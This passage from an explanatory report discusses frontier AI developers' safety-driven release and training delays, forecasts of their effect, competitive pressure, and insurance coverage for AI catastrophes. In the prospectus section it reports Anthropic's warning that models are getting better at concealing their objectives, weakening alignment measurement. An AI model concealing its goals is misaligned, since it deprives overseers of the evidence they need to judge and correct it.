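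In this case OpenAI put a safety standard ahead of a release date, which is good evidence that the standard had some influence on its decision. But the standard covered behavior in tests and set no limit on the chance of catastrophe, so the decision doesn't show how much risk OpenAI would accept.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Both decisions are precautionary, and the pause has the advantage that Anthropic stated a condition for ending it. Outsiders would need to know how much better the filters have to be to judge that condition.

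The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. The figure is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic continued this practice as AI took over its research, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

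Amodei suggests that the law should require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the rules for using a model inside the company matter more than a short gap between training runs.

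### The cost of holding back

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good safety practices because they compete for the same staff and customers. When recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

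In reply, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence of competitive pressure. The company gave up its unconditional limit on risk because other developers might not follow one. That may have been sensible, but it means that less careful companies can now affect how much risk Anthropic accepts.

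Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Employees can see evidence that outsiders can't, but the report doesn't establish how many share these doubts or how large they think the danger is.

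Anthropic's October prospectus was written for investors, so it describes these risks mainly as threats to the business. According to EconoTimes, the company warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. The company added that holding back a model could damage its customer relationships and competitive position.

Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus because investors may sue over risks they weren't told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it shows that Anthropic knows insurance might not cover one. Nolan reports that Anthropic also says in the filing that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, partly because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. If so, future release decisions could rest on worse evidence than those made in 2026.

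### Developers' own insurance

Little is publicly known about what insurance the developers hold. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.003 percent of the harm in the worked example.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money for claims and creating a captive insurer. Anthropic was already using its own funds for part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. A company that self-insures has reason to save only for claims it expects to pay, so the amount it sets aside reflects its private cost. A captive can make money available sooner after an ordinary lawsuit, but in a catastrophe it would add little to what victims could recover, because most of its money would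 have come from the developer.
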